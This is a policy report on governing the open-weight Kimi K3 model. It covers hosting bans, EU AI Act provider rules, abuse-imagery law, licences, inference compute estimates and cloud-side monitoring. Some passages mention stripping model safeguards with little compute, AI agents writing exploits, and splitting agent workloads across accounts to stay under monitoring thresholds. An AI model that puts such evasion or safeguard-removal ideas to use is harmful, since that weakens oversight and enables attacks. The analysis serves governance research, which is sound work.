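American cloud companies were serving Chinese models well before K3. In February 2026, AWS announced support for models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.AI, Moonshot and Alibaba on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models (*Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). By 30 July, three days after Moonshot published K3's weights, Microsoft's Azure customers could use the model through Fireworks AI, a model-serving company, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

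Moonshot then tried to earn money from its freely available model. In late August, Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* reported that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the three companies' revenue from K3 on their clouds. Moonshot and the cloud companies had yet to agree on how to split the revenue, who could see customers' data, and how to audit token counts. Analysts told Reuters that few customers were likely to run such a large model on their own infrastructure, which makes the big clouds Moonshot's main route to business customers.

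Moonshot's talks with Amazon succeeded. On 21 September, two months after Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions, *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026) reported that K3 was available on Amazon's Bedrock and that Moonshot would receive a share of revenue based on usage. Moonshot was still negotiating with other foreign cloud companies. In October, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 joined Bedrock on similar terms, according to UDN's *智譜GLM-5.3在亞馬遜上架 開啟海外收入分成合作模式*. The same article says Anthropic made about 47% of its 2025 sales through the Amazon and Google clouds, which suggests how much business a developer could lose if cloud companies dropped its models.

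#### What a hosting ban would cover

MGR Online's *AI จีนต้นทุนต่ำบุกสหรัฐ! ถกGoogle–Amazon–Microsoft ขอแบ่งรายได้30%* suggests that if the US government blacklisted Moonshot, Google, Amazon and Microsoft might have to stop dealing with it or apply for licences. That would threaten the revenue-sharing deals, but a company can run K3's public weights without dealing with Moonshot. To remove K3 from American clouds, the government would have to ban serving the model itself.

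Even that might miss customers who install K3 on rented machines. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces a guide to two ways of doing this. In both, Amazon supplies the hardware but the customer operates the model. A rule covering this would have to make cloud companies find out what their customers run, which goes further than the identity checks the November rule requires of some overseas data centres.

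The table compares three possible bans. It assumes that the US government writes each one narrowly and that companies obey it.

| How someone uses K3 | Ban on dealing with Moonshot | Ban on US companies serving K3 | Ban on running K3 on US clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through Amazon Bedrock | Ends the revenue-sharing deal, perhaps not the service | Stops it | Stops it |
| On machines rented from a US cloud | No effect | Probably no effect | Stops it if the cloud company can detect K3 |
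| Through Moonshot's own service | Stops US customers | No effect | No effect |
| Through a foreign serving company | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| On the user's own hardware | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A ban that covered only American hosts could make one security problem worse, because an American business that moved from Bedrock to Moonshot's own service would send its prompts to a Chinese company instead of an American one. Moonshot sells K3 directly for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026) reports that K3's successor costs a third less. The government could also prohibit businesses from using Moonshot's service, but it would then have to police every customer as well as a few hosts.

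Such a ban would also meet resistance. *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (Global Times, 2026) cites US reports that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked the government not to cut off Chinese open models. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting US policy as a failure, but the start-ups' objection is plausible because many of them build on these models.

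A better use of this power would be to let companies serve K3 only if they screen dangerous requests and keep records for investigators. Amazon would probably comply because it has a large business to protect, but others would not. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering API access to 3,930 of the image models in their study. Courts would find it easier to stop those two than to pursue thousands of uploaders, if the companies were in a country willing to act.

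### Deployers and companies that modify models

Governments have the most control over deployers when they are the customer. In February 2025, Australia ordered its federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. New York State banned the DeepSeek app from government devices the same month. These bans make sense if the worry is that data will reach China, but they are less suited to restricting use of the model itself. Its weights are published, so an agency can use them through an American cloud without installing the app or contacting the company.

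The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 is broader because it bars the Defense Department from using AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent company, High-Flyer, wherever the model runs. But such a rule still has to define when a modified model stops being Chinese. An agency could buy the coding agent Composer 2, for example, without knowing that Cursor had used a Kimi model to help build it. Officials can require suppliers to declare what their products contain, and a supplier that lies to win a federal contract risks heavy damages under the False Claims Act. That gives suppliers a strong incentive to answer honestly, but it doesn't affect people who never sell to the government.

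Sector rules apply to private businesses, usually regardless of where a model came from. A lender that refuses a loan has to explain why, whether it used GPT or GLM. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring and credit scoring will have to assign trained staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027 or later, depending on the type of system.

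The AI Act's rules on models fall mainly on a model's provider, normally its developer. European Commission guidelines of July 2025 also treat a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it compares its own compute with a third of the Act's threshold. That threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models.

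For the earlier example model, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, someone modifying it would become the provider only after using more than 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 3.3 trillion tokens. That would take 750 H100s about 11 weeks at 40% utilisation. The attack that restored dangerous biological knowledge in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments used about 1/1,800 of the original compute, so it would have needed about 600 times as much compute to exceed that threshold.

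The test therefore identifies companies that do almost enough work to have built a new model, which makes it a sensible way to decide who should write the documentation. It is a poor measure of danger, because someone can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that work.

Another part of the guidelines may affect more deployers. If a developer in Beijing, for example, clearly excludes Europe from a model's distribution, but a company builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe anyway, the company counts as the model's provider and must meet the provider's duties itself.

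### Users

Criminal law applies to users whatever model they use and wherever they got it. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act punishes publication, so it doesn't cover someone who makes an image of an adult and keeps it private.

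Other laws target the tools. In February 2025 the UK government introduced legislation to make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images. This would let the police act before anyone has used the tool. The offence is easiest to prove if the publisher has advertised the tool's purpose, as with the 1,105 models that Wang and colleagues classified as promoting sexual content involving minors. It is harder to prove against someone who adapts a model at home without advertising it. The EU omnibus law that delayed the duties on deployers also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material from 2 December 2026, but the ban is too recent to have an enforcement record.

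Police do catch some offenders. Europol announced in February 2025 that Operation Cumberland, an international investigation of AI-generated child abuse images, had identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests. The main suspect, a Danish man, ran a website where people paid a small sum to see images he had made. The website gave police a way to find other people involved, who would have been much harder to find if each had generated images alone.

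*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites 67,000 reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 2024, up from 4,700 in 2023. These reports are not proven crimes, and some concerned grooming guides or undressing apps rather than images. The paper also cites a 26,362% rise between 2024 and 2025 in realistic AI videos of child abuse found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The percentage is so high partly because the charity found only 13 such videos in 2024, but the 3,440 it found in 2025 are still alarming.

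US constitutional law also limits the prosecution of private behaviour. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children in his own home. The judge allowed charges of producing and distributing the images to continue, and prosecutors appealed against the dismissal.

### Licence terms

Most open-weight models come with a licence, which may prohibit weapons development or require large businesses to pay. Normally only the licensor can enforce it. A victim of misuse is not a party to the agreement, and a government cannot prosecute someone merely for breaking a private company's terms.

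Moonshot's licence for K3 requires large commercial providers to negotiate a revenue share, according to MGR Online. Amazon has agreed to pay one. Amazon earns a lot from Bedrock, publicly advertises the models it serves and would be easy to sue. Moonshot can also negotiate a right to audit Amazon's token counts, whereas it can't count the tokens on a stranger's computer. If US sanctions made payment illegal, a large American host that continued to serve K3 might break the licence.

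The law behind these licences is uncertain. Copyright may not protect weights, because a training run, not a human author, sets their values. Without copyright, a licence could still bind people who agreed to it as a contract, but probably not someone who downloaded the file from a mirror without agreeing to anything.

Licences have a poor record against misuse. Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for sexual images. Users could switch the filter off, and Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues found that some publishers of prohibited image models protect their own work more effectively by putting forbidden words in a model's description, so that another site's moderators will block anyone who tries to upload a copy.

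### Regulating use instead of release

Many supporters of open weights think governments should concentrate on how models are used. In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that everyone should answer for the decisions they control. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, product builders for what a system can access and which actions need human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers need licences, and in many US states a victim can sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who then caused a crash.

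The argument works well for ordinary commercial use. If a hospital lets a chatbot change prescriptions without a doctor's approval, that is a bad decision whichever model it chose, and the hospital can reverse it. The hospital also has money for damages, a reputation to lose and an address where a court can send an order. So do Amazon and Hugging Face. Somebody who downloads K3 from a mirror to attack a power grid may have none of these, and nothing on the copy identifies its owner.

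Punishment also can't reverse a catastrophe. If an attack causes $10 billion in damage and the attacker owns $50,000, seizing all of it would cover 0.0005% of the loss. The threat of prison may deter a fraudster who hopes to enjoy the money, but it will do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack or who works for a hostile government.

Even for less extreme harms, the history of image generators suggests that release decisions matter. When OpenAI launched DALL-E 2 as a hosted model in April 2022, it filtered the training data, screened requests and could suspend users. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make intimate images of particular individuals. Stable Diffusion came out four months later with open weights, and variants of it soon became effective at making such images. The comparison is imperfect because Stable Diffusion's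 training data contained a lot of sexual material and volunteers quickly built software to customise the model. But the open release made that customisation possible, and laws against individual users did not prevent the abuse that followed.

Buytaert accepts that his approach has limits, because a release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control over a catastrophically dangerous model. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he considered it "just a matter of time". He would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier, and that blocking it would reduce the danger rather than move access to another country.

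His principle also gives developers an incentive to give up control. A company that hosts a model has to monitor it for as long as customers use it, while a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its control and, if the principle is read carelessly, most of its responsibility. To avoid rewarding this, the law would have to treat publishing the weights as the developer's most serious decision. Officials would also need test results before publication to apply Buytaert's standard of clear evidence, and the US review framework reportedly does not ask developers of open-weight models for any.

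## How much compute it takes to run a published model

Someone who downloads a model's weights still needs a machine that can run them. A laptop can run many small models, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs a server that few people own. Hardware costs therefore limit large-scale use of a published model, but they do much less to stop someone who needs only a few answers.

### The memory rule and Kimi K3

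A model runs at a useful speed only if the machine can hold its weights in memory:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

Developers usually train with 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Rounding the numbers to fewer bits, which engineers call quantisation, shrinks the file but can make the model less accurate. As the official model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, explains, the company trained K3 in its later stages to work with four-bit weights. At half a byte each, they take up:

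2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the weights.

The actual file is a little larger, at 1,561 gigabytes according to AMD (2026), a chipmaker that competes with Nvidia. Some of the weights still use 16 bits, and the four-bit format also stores a shared scaling number for each small block of weights, as the cloud company Hyperstack explains. The minimum is therefore 20 H100s. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a user would need three servers, which would leave about 360 gigabytes for working memory.

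K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses few of its weights for each token. In nearly every layer, a token passes through only 16 of 896 specialised parts, called experts. K3 therefore does only as much arithmetic per token as a model with 104 billion parameters, or about 2.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP by the 2N rule. But it needs memory for all its weights, because the next token may need different experts.

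Working memory mostly holds the model's record of the text so far. In a standard transformer, every layer stores something about each earlier token, which means long conversations take up a lot of memory. In K3, only 24 of the 93 layers store something about each token, and the other 69 keep a summary of fixed size. AMD estimates that a million-token conversation adds about 15.5 gigabytes per chip on an eight-chip server. The total, about 124 gigabytes, is less than a tenth of the size of the weights.

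### One server is enough for one copy

A single current server can run K3. AMD calculates that the weights and one conversation of a million tokens fill 71% of the memory on eight of its MI355X chips. AMD tested the server on 1,319 school mathematics problems with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, so it had not yet shown that the longest conversations work.

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, reports that eight of Nvidia's B300 chips are also enough, though K3 "can barely fit" on them. It says a user with the older B200 would need at least 16 chips. The tight fit is a bigger problem for a company with customers than for one person, because a server with room for one long conversation may not have room for hundreds.

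Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, but running a single copy takes far fewer. Hyperstack explains that Moonshot recommends this many because K3 runs more efficiently across a large group of closely connected chips.

Price is a more serious obstacle, at least to ownership. *Kimi K3*, a guide from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, calls owning an eight-chip B300 server "cost-prohibitive for many teams" and recommends renting one. Vast.ai profits from that advice, but renting is cheaper for occasional use. Suppose, for illustration, that the server costs $500,000 to buy or $6 per chip per hour to rent, though actual prices vary by supplier and contract. Renting the server would cost $48 an hour. An afternoon's use would cost less than $300, and it would take about 14 months of continuous use for the rent to equal the purchase price.

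K3 also runs fast enough to be useful. vLLM measured it at 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and K3 checks them all in one pass, raised that to 370. At 118 tokens a second, a 100,000-token chain of reasoning takes 14 minutes.

People who can tolerate slow answers may not need a data-centre server. One user in the Hugging Face discussion *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3* recommends connecting 16 DGX Sparks, small desktop machines from Nvidia, as the most cost-effective choice. Ordinary server memory could also hold most of the model. According to AMD's breakdown of the file, each token uses about 26 gigabytes of expert weights, selected separately for each token, and roughly 110 gigabytes of weights shared by all tokens. Four gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each could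 hold the shared weights. If the ordinary memory delivered 400 gigabytes a second, K3 could generate at most 15 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, but someone with a single question could leave the machine running overnight.

### What 750 H100s can run

The US remote-access rule lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100s in one data centre without a licence. Together, these chips have 60 terabytes of memory, enough for 42 copies of K3 at 1.4 terabytes each. They could hold 38 copies at the file's actual size, or 31 if each copy is given three whole servers. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 13 months on the same chips. The limit therefore seriously delays a developer but hardly affects someone who wants to run one copy of a finished model.

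The number of copies also understates what the chips can do, because one loaded copy can work on many conversations at once. AMD lists the MI355X's top speed as 10.1 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations a second, so eight of them could in theory do the arithmetic for almost 390,000 tokens a second, though real servers process far fewer.

A rougher but more realistic estimate starts from training speed. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s do about 2.96 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. If they manage a tenth of that when generating text, the assumption used earlier for a training cluster, the output is:

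2.96 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2.08 × 10¹¹) ≈ 142,000 tokens a second

That would support about 2,800 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. Agents also have to read files and web pages, so the real number would be lower. A company below the US threshold could still run hundreds of agents, and probably more than a thousand.

### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, thinks the cost of running models could make published weights less important. He first argued this in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). For years, developers made models more capable mainly by spending more on pre-training. The developer paid for this once, and anyone who obtained the weights got the benefit for free. Newer models also do better on tasks by reasoning for longer, which someone must pay for each time.

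If a model needs 100 times as much inference to reach a new level of ability, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Someone who downloads published weights or steals private ones avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone using the model on a large scale. Ord concluded in February 2025 that open-weight models could become much less valuable to their users and also less dangerous.

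Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, repeated the argument in October but weakened it, saying that heavy inference would "somewhat" reduce the benefits and risks of open weights. He also made an important exception for chemical and biological weapons, because a person looking for help with one may need good answers to only a few questions, and longer reasoning could let more models provide them.

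A rule of thumb in the February essay suggests how large this effect could be. It measures both kinds of compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

With 10,000 times the usual inference, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷. If a normal answer takes 1,000 tokens, the longer one takes 10 million and would cost $150 at Moonshot's price for K3's output. That is affordable for someone with a single question, but not for a company with a million questions a day. Ord cautions that many methods stop improving well before this point, so the rule is an optimistic estimate of what extra reasoning can do.

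#### Inference that goes back into training

Ord contrasts this with developers using the extra inference to train the next model. A model thinks for a long time about many problems, the developer keeps the best results, and a new model learns to produce similar results with less thought. Then the developer repeats the process with the new model.

His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The program combined a neural network's quick judgement with a slow search through possible moves. It played 25,000 games against itself this way, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured. The improved network made the next round of searching stronger.

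Ord finds the effects of this case less clear, and thinks they could range from a revival of pre-training to very rapid self-improvement. The implication for open weights is fairly simple. The developer has already used the compute for the thinking and stored much of the benefit in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets that benefit with little compute. This mostly removes Ord's reason for worrying less about published weights.

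#### What tasks cost now

K3 always reasons before it answers, and users can set its effort to low, high or max. Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmark tests at max, so users who want that performance have to pay for that much reasoning. Moonshot also benefited from reasoning done earlier, during reinforcement learning. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot copied reasoning from Claude, Moonshot also avoided some of the cost of producing it.

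The leading American companies are quickly increasing their use of inference for research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. This is only indirect evidence for Ord's contrasting case, because the agents may be writing ordinary software rather than producing training data.

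The cost of serious misuse is already low. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) asked AI agents to write working attacks on QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. In one hard version of the task, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chained seven function calls to get past the defences. It used 50 million tokens in just over three hours, at a cost of about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, so he puts the true cost closer to $150.

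He warns that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 each, even with published security fixes to work from. That might discourage a bored teenager, but it would not discourage a criminal gang that expects to make far more from a single victim.

The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI found that the price per token at the same performance dropped more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* puts the fall at 10 to 100 times within six to 18 months, but notes that agents can take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task. The best performance can therefore stay expensive while last year's becomes cheap. If an attack costs $1,000 today and the price falls tenfold in 18 months, the same attack will then cost $100. Ord's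 argument works for large operations that need the newest abilities, but the cost of a single attack delays attackers at most briefly.

### Which harms need a lot of compute

The table estimates the hardware needed for four kinds of misuse. The amounts of work are illustrative, and the H100 figures use the same assumptions as the estimate for 750 chips. The table also assumes that K3 can do each task, but nobody has shown that it can do all four.

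| Harm | Amount of work | Hardware to do it with K3 | Does compute limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dangerous answer | 100,000 tokens of reasoning | One eight-chip server for less than an hour | No |
| Sustained intrusion | 1 billion tokens, or 20 tasks like Heelan's | One eight-chip server for a few days | Very little |
| Mass fraud | 2,000 tokens for each of a million people | 24 H100s for about five days | Little, because smaller models may be enough |
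| Thousands of agents | 5,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second | About 1,300 H100s for as long as they run | Yes |

A single dangerous answer takes almost no compute to generate. Whether the user gets it depends on what information the model contains, whether anyone has removed its refusals, and whether the user can recognise a correct answer, and a limit on compute affects none of these.

An intrusion takes longer because the attacker has to explore the network, try different routes and respond to the defenders. The attacker spends most of that time waiting and reading, so a small amount of hardware is enough. The attack's success depends much more on the model's skill than on how many copies are running.

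Fraud needs more text because the criminal has to contact many people to find a few victims. But a weaker model can write scam emails, and one with 8 billion parameters needs less than a tenth of K3's compute per token. Running on one H100, it could write all two billion tokens in about nine days.

Compute becomes a real constraint only when thousands of capable agents work at the same time. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the 5,000 agents in the table would cost $324,000 a day, not counting input tokens. Running them on rented chips might be cheaper, but the operator would have to find 1,300 H100s when demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A government or a large company could afford this, but most criminals could not. A gang with 26 H100s might still run a hundred agents.

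### Harm campaigns on cheap hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) is the most direct test of whether compute limits fraud and propaganda. Prateek Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated the hardware someone would need to use models below 30 billion parameters for several kinds of digital harm, including disinformation, targeted email fraud, voice cloning and deepfakes.

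He based the size of each campaign on a real case, such as a network of automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit, or an email scam that cost companies millions of dollars. Otherwise he could have made the compute look large or small by choosing a different number of posts. He then divided each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the compute needed to generate them on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. Since nobody knows exactly how long each message would be or which model a criminal would choose, he repeated the calculation many times with different lengths and models.

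One V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could supply the compute in most of the estimates. Ten V100s would exceed even the upper estimates for every campaign, and Puri found that they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. Their combined TPP is about 20,000, and the US remote-access threshold of 12 million is 600 times as high.

He also measured ordinary uses of AI, including call transcription, spam detection and protein research, and each needed more compute than any of the harm campaigns. A compute limit strict enough to prevent the fraud would therefore block the work of a biology laboratory or a call centre first.

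The study shows that cheap hardware can generate the material but not that the material would work, an important weakness that Puri acknowledges. Some of the research he cites suggests that it could. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and in another, people identified deepfake images only about 60% of the time. But he also relies on results for Claude 3.5, a much larger hosted model, and argues that open models below 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a public ranking. That ranking is based on general conversation, so it is weak evidence that a model can run a scam.

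A fraudster also needs working email or social media accounts, a list of targets and a way to collect the money without getting caught. These may limit fraud more than compute does. That strengthens Puri's main conclusion, because even if a government made the compute ten times as expensive, the total cost of the crime would barely change.

### Falling hardware needs

The hardware needed for any given ability is also shrinking, partly because of compression. Storing most of K3's weights in four bits has already reduced the file from 5.6 terabytes to less than a third of that. Rounding the weights much further would probably damage the model, but users can also prune it by deleting the experts they need least. *Kimi-K2 family*, a community guide by 0xsero, forecasts that a version of Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 with a third of its experts deleted will write 30 to 50 tokens a second on four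 workstation graphics cards. The forecast covers only speed, and the pruning may also remove abilities that the user wanted.

New models can match older ones at a much smaller size. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to score 35% on a combination of six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The best model in his data scored only 52%, so the finding covers abilities that are modest by late-2026 standards. Developers may also have tuned small models for the tests.

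Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared the best open models that would fit on the top MacBook Pro in May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop had 128 gigabytes of memory on both dates, but the best model's score on a widely used index rose from 10 to 47, according to *The Hardware Stood Still*. This shows that a limit on hardware would not have stopped the improvement, although a score nearly five times as high does not mean the newer model is nearly five times as intelligent.

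Smaller versions of strong models also reduce the compute needed. Z.AI has published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At four bits each, its weights would take up 160 gigabytes, so three H100s could run it with memory to spare. Epoch AI used the full GLM-5.3, not Flash, for the Firefox attacks. Other developers have improved a model without increasing its size. K3.1 Pro's file is the same size as K3's and runs on the same eight-chip server, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026).

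Large operators are also getting more work from each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while the total compute of AI chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute can do about 1.8 times as much agent work. If the improvement continued and applied to rented clusters, a limit that allows 2,800 agents this year would allow about 5,000 next year and 9,000 the year after. Some of the gain probably comes from faster memory in newer chips, and owners of old H100s wouldn't get that part.

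The broadest measure of falling hardware needs is the time it takes the best performance to reach a consumer graphics card. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from August 2025, is six to 12 months. It compared the best models available at any price with open models small enough to run on a single card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the lag was six or seven months on three of Epoch AI's four measures and 12 months on the fourth, LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

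Epoch AI warns that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. The estimate is also more than a year old, and it relied on question-and-answer tests and votes, which are weak evidence of whether a small model can carry out a long intrusion. Such an intrusion requires a model to keep track of a lot of text and recover from its own mistakes, and a 32-gigabyte card has little memory for either a large model or that much text.

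Ahmad Osman gave a longer timeline in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), predicting that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after GLM-5.2 came out. He called his estimate conservative. Hugging Face's investigators used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on their company. If Osman is right, anyone who has that card in a gaming computer will by then be able to run a similarly useful model without renting data-centre chips.

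## Whether limits on running models can be enforced

Only an operation with thousands of capable agents clearly needs a lot of compute. Running 5,000 agents on Kimi K3 would take about 1,300 H100s. A government could try to prevent such an operation by controlling the machines, whatever model they run. Officials would have to notice the operation, work out that it was harmful, and find someone who could switch it off.

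### Why inference is harder to police than training

An operator can run 5,000 agents as separate jobs, whereas a training run is one job spread over thousands of chips. If each copy of K3 needs three H100 servers, the operator needs 55 copies, and each could be in a different data centre under a different name. Each copy would use 24 chips, with about a thirtieth of the processing performance at which the US remote-access rule starts to require a licence. The rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, which makes sense for training, but sites running agents don't need to be linked because the operator can give each one its own list of tasks.

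Slow connections are not much of an obstacle to running agents. At about four bytes per token, 5,000 agents together write one megabyte of text a second, about as much data as one or two high-definition video streams. The files and web pages they read would add to this. By comparison, a single uncompressed update for a 72-billion-parameter model in training is 144 gigabytes.

A single copy of a model can run in several places, with each machine holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next. For a model with an internal width of 10,000, each handover transfers about 20 kilobytes per token. Four handovers of 50 milliseconds each would limit a conversation to five tokens a second, but the machines could work on other conversations in the meantime. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) names Petals and Bittensor among the networks that already split inference between machines whose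 owners need not trust one another.

Old chips are also more useful for inference than for training. The slowest chip in a training run can hold up all the others, whereas a slow chip with its own copy of a model only handles fewer requests. Memory is still a constraint. Holding K3's file would take about 50 of Nvidia's old V100s, even in the 32-gigabyte version, though smaller models need far fewer.

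Limits on running models are hard to enforce mainly because harmful inference looks like ordinary business. Few companies do very large training runs, so a regulator can ask about each one. But many companies run agents all day to write code or answer customers. An agent that looks for flaws in its owner's network uses a chip in much the same way as an intruder's agent does.

### What each control observes

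The table compares the main controls on general computing power. None of them requires anyone to read what users type.

| Control | What someone observes | What they infer | Likely false alarms | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Name, owners, payment details, stated purpose | Whether the customer is forbidden or suspicious | New companies, people with similar names, firms with complicated ownership | Cloud companies hold more identity documents |
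| Billing records | Chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power | How large the operation is and how long it lasts | Any large lawful customer | Records can reveal a company's plans |
| Workload classification | Power, network traffic, chip and memory activity | Whether the job is training, inference or something else | Scientific computing that resembles AI | The cloud company learns what kind of work its customers do |
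| Location checks | How long a chip takes to answer a signal | How far away the chip can be | Chips on slow connections | Owners reveal where they keep their chips |
| Meters and licences in chips | Number of operations | Whether the owner has stayed within an allowance | Lawful owners whose licence fails to renew | Depends on what the chip reports |

### Identity checks on cloud customers

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to check who their foreign customers were. *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains that the companies would have had to set up programmes to identify, assess and track these customers. The department could also have prohibited or restricted dealings with particular foreigners or whole jurisdictions after finding that they had abused US cloud services for cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry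 and Security said that the checks would extend to foreign resellers and that other industries already had similar requirements.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the identity checks in President Biden's order on AI into practice, but the rule never took effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) is therefore too generous in calling the checks a "functional precedent".

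The closest thing to a replacement is the remote-access rule of November 2026, which requires chip suppliers to ask who a foreign data centre's customers are. Jones Day notes that suppliers whose sales need no licence must still warn buyers that a later change of use could require one. They must also tell buyers to follow the US guidance on knowing their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

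The two measures would apply to different customers. The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers of US cloud companies, from any country. The 2026 rule mainly covers large amounts of computing power that data centres outside the United States provide to Chinese companies. A Brazilian fraudster who rents 24 H100s in Virginia would have had to prove his identity under the proposal, but the 2026 rule does not require it.

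A criminal can also pass an identity check with a shell company or a borrowed passport, and then lie about what the chips are for. The check mainly makes this more expensive and gives investigators a name to start from. It also means cloud companies hold more identity documents that thieves could steal, so it makes more sense for large rentals than for a student renting a single chip.

Researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggest that cloud companies count chip-hours to decide which customers deserve attention. A company would add up each customer's use and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. It would not need to see the customer's code or data.

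Suppose the threshold is the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP for training, which takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and the warning comes at a tenth of that. The operator with 5,000 agents would trigger it after about 22 days if all the chips were in one account. If the operator split them between 55 accounts, each would use only about 17,000 chip-hours a month, or 0.25% of the threshold. The five-day fraud from the previous section, on 24 H100s, would use fewer than 3,000 chip-hours. A warning low enough to catch either would also flag a great many ordinary businesses.

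### Cloud companies as intermediaries

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments. According to Ansari's summary, the companies would secure systems, keep records, verify what customers say, and enforce rules. These companies rent out machines for both training and inference, so the idea also applies to running models.

Much of what is needed to enforce limits already exists. Cloud companies record chip-hours, chip types and network use to bill customers and detect fraud. They can also suspend accounts, so they are one of the few parties that can both notice an operation and stop it. According to Ansari's hardware paper, Heim and colleagues rate both the record-keeping and the power to cut customers off as highly feasible.

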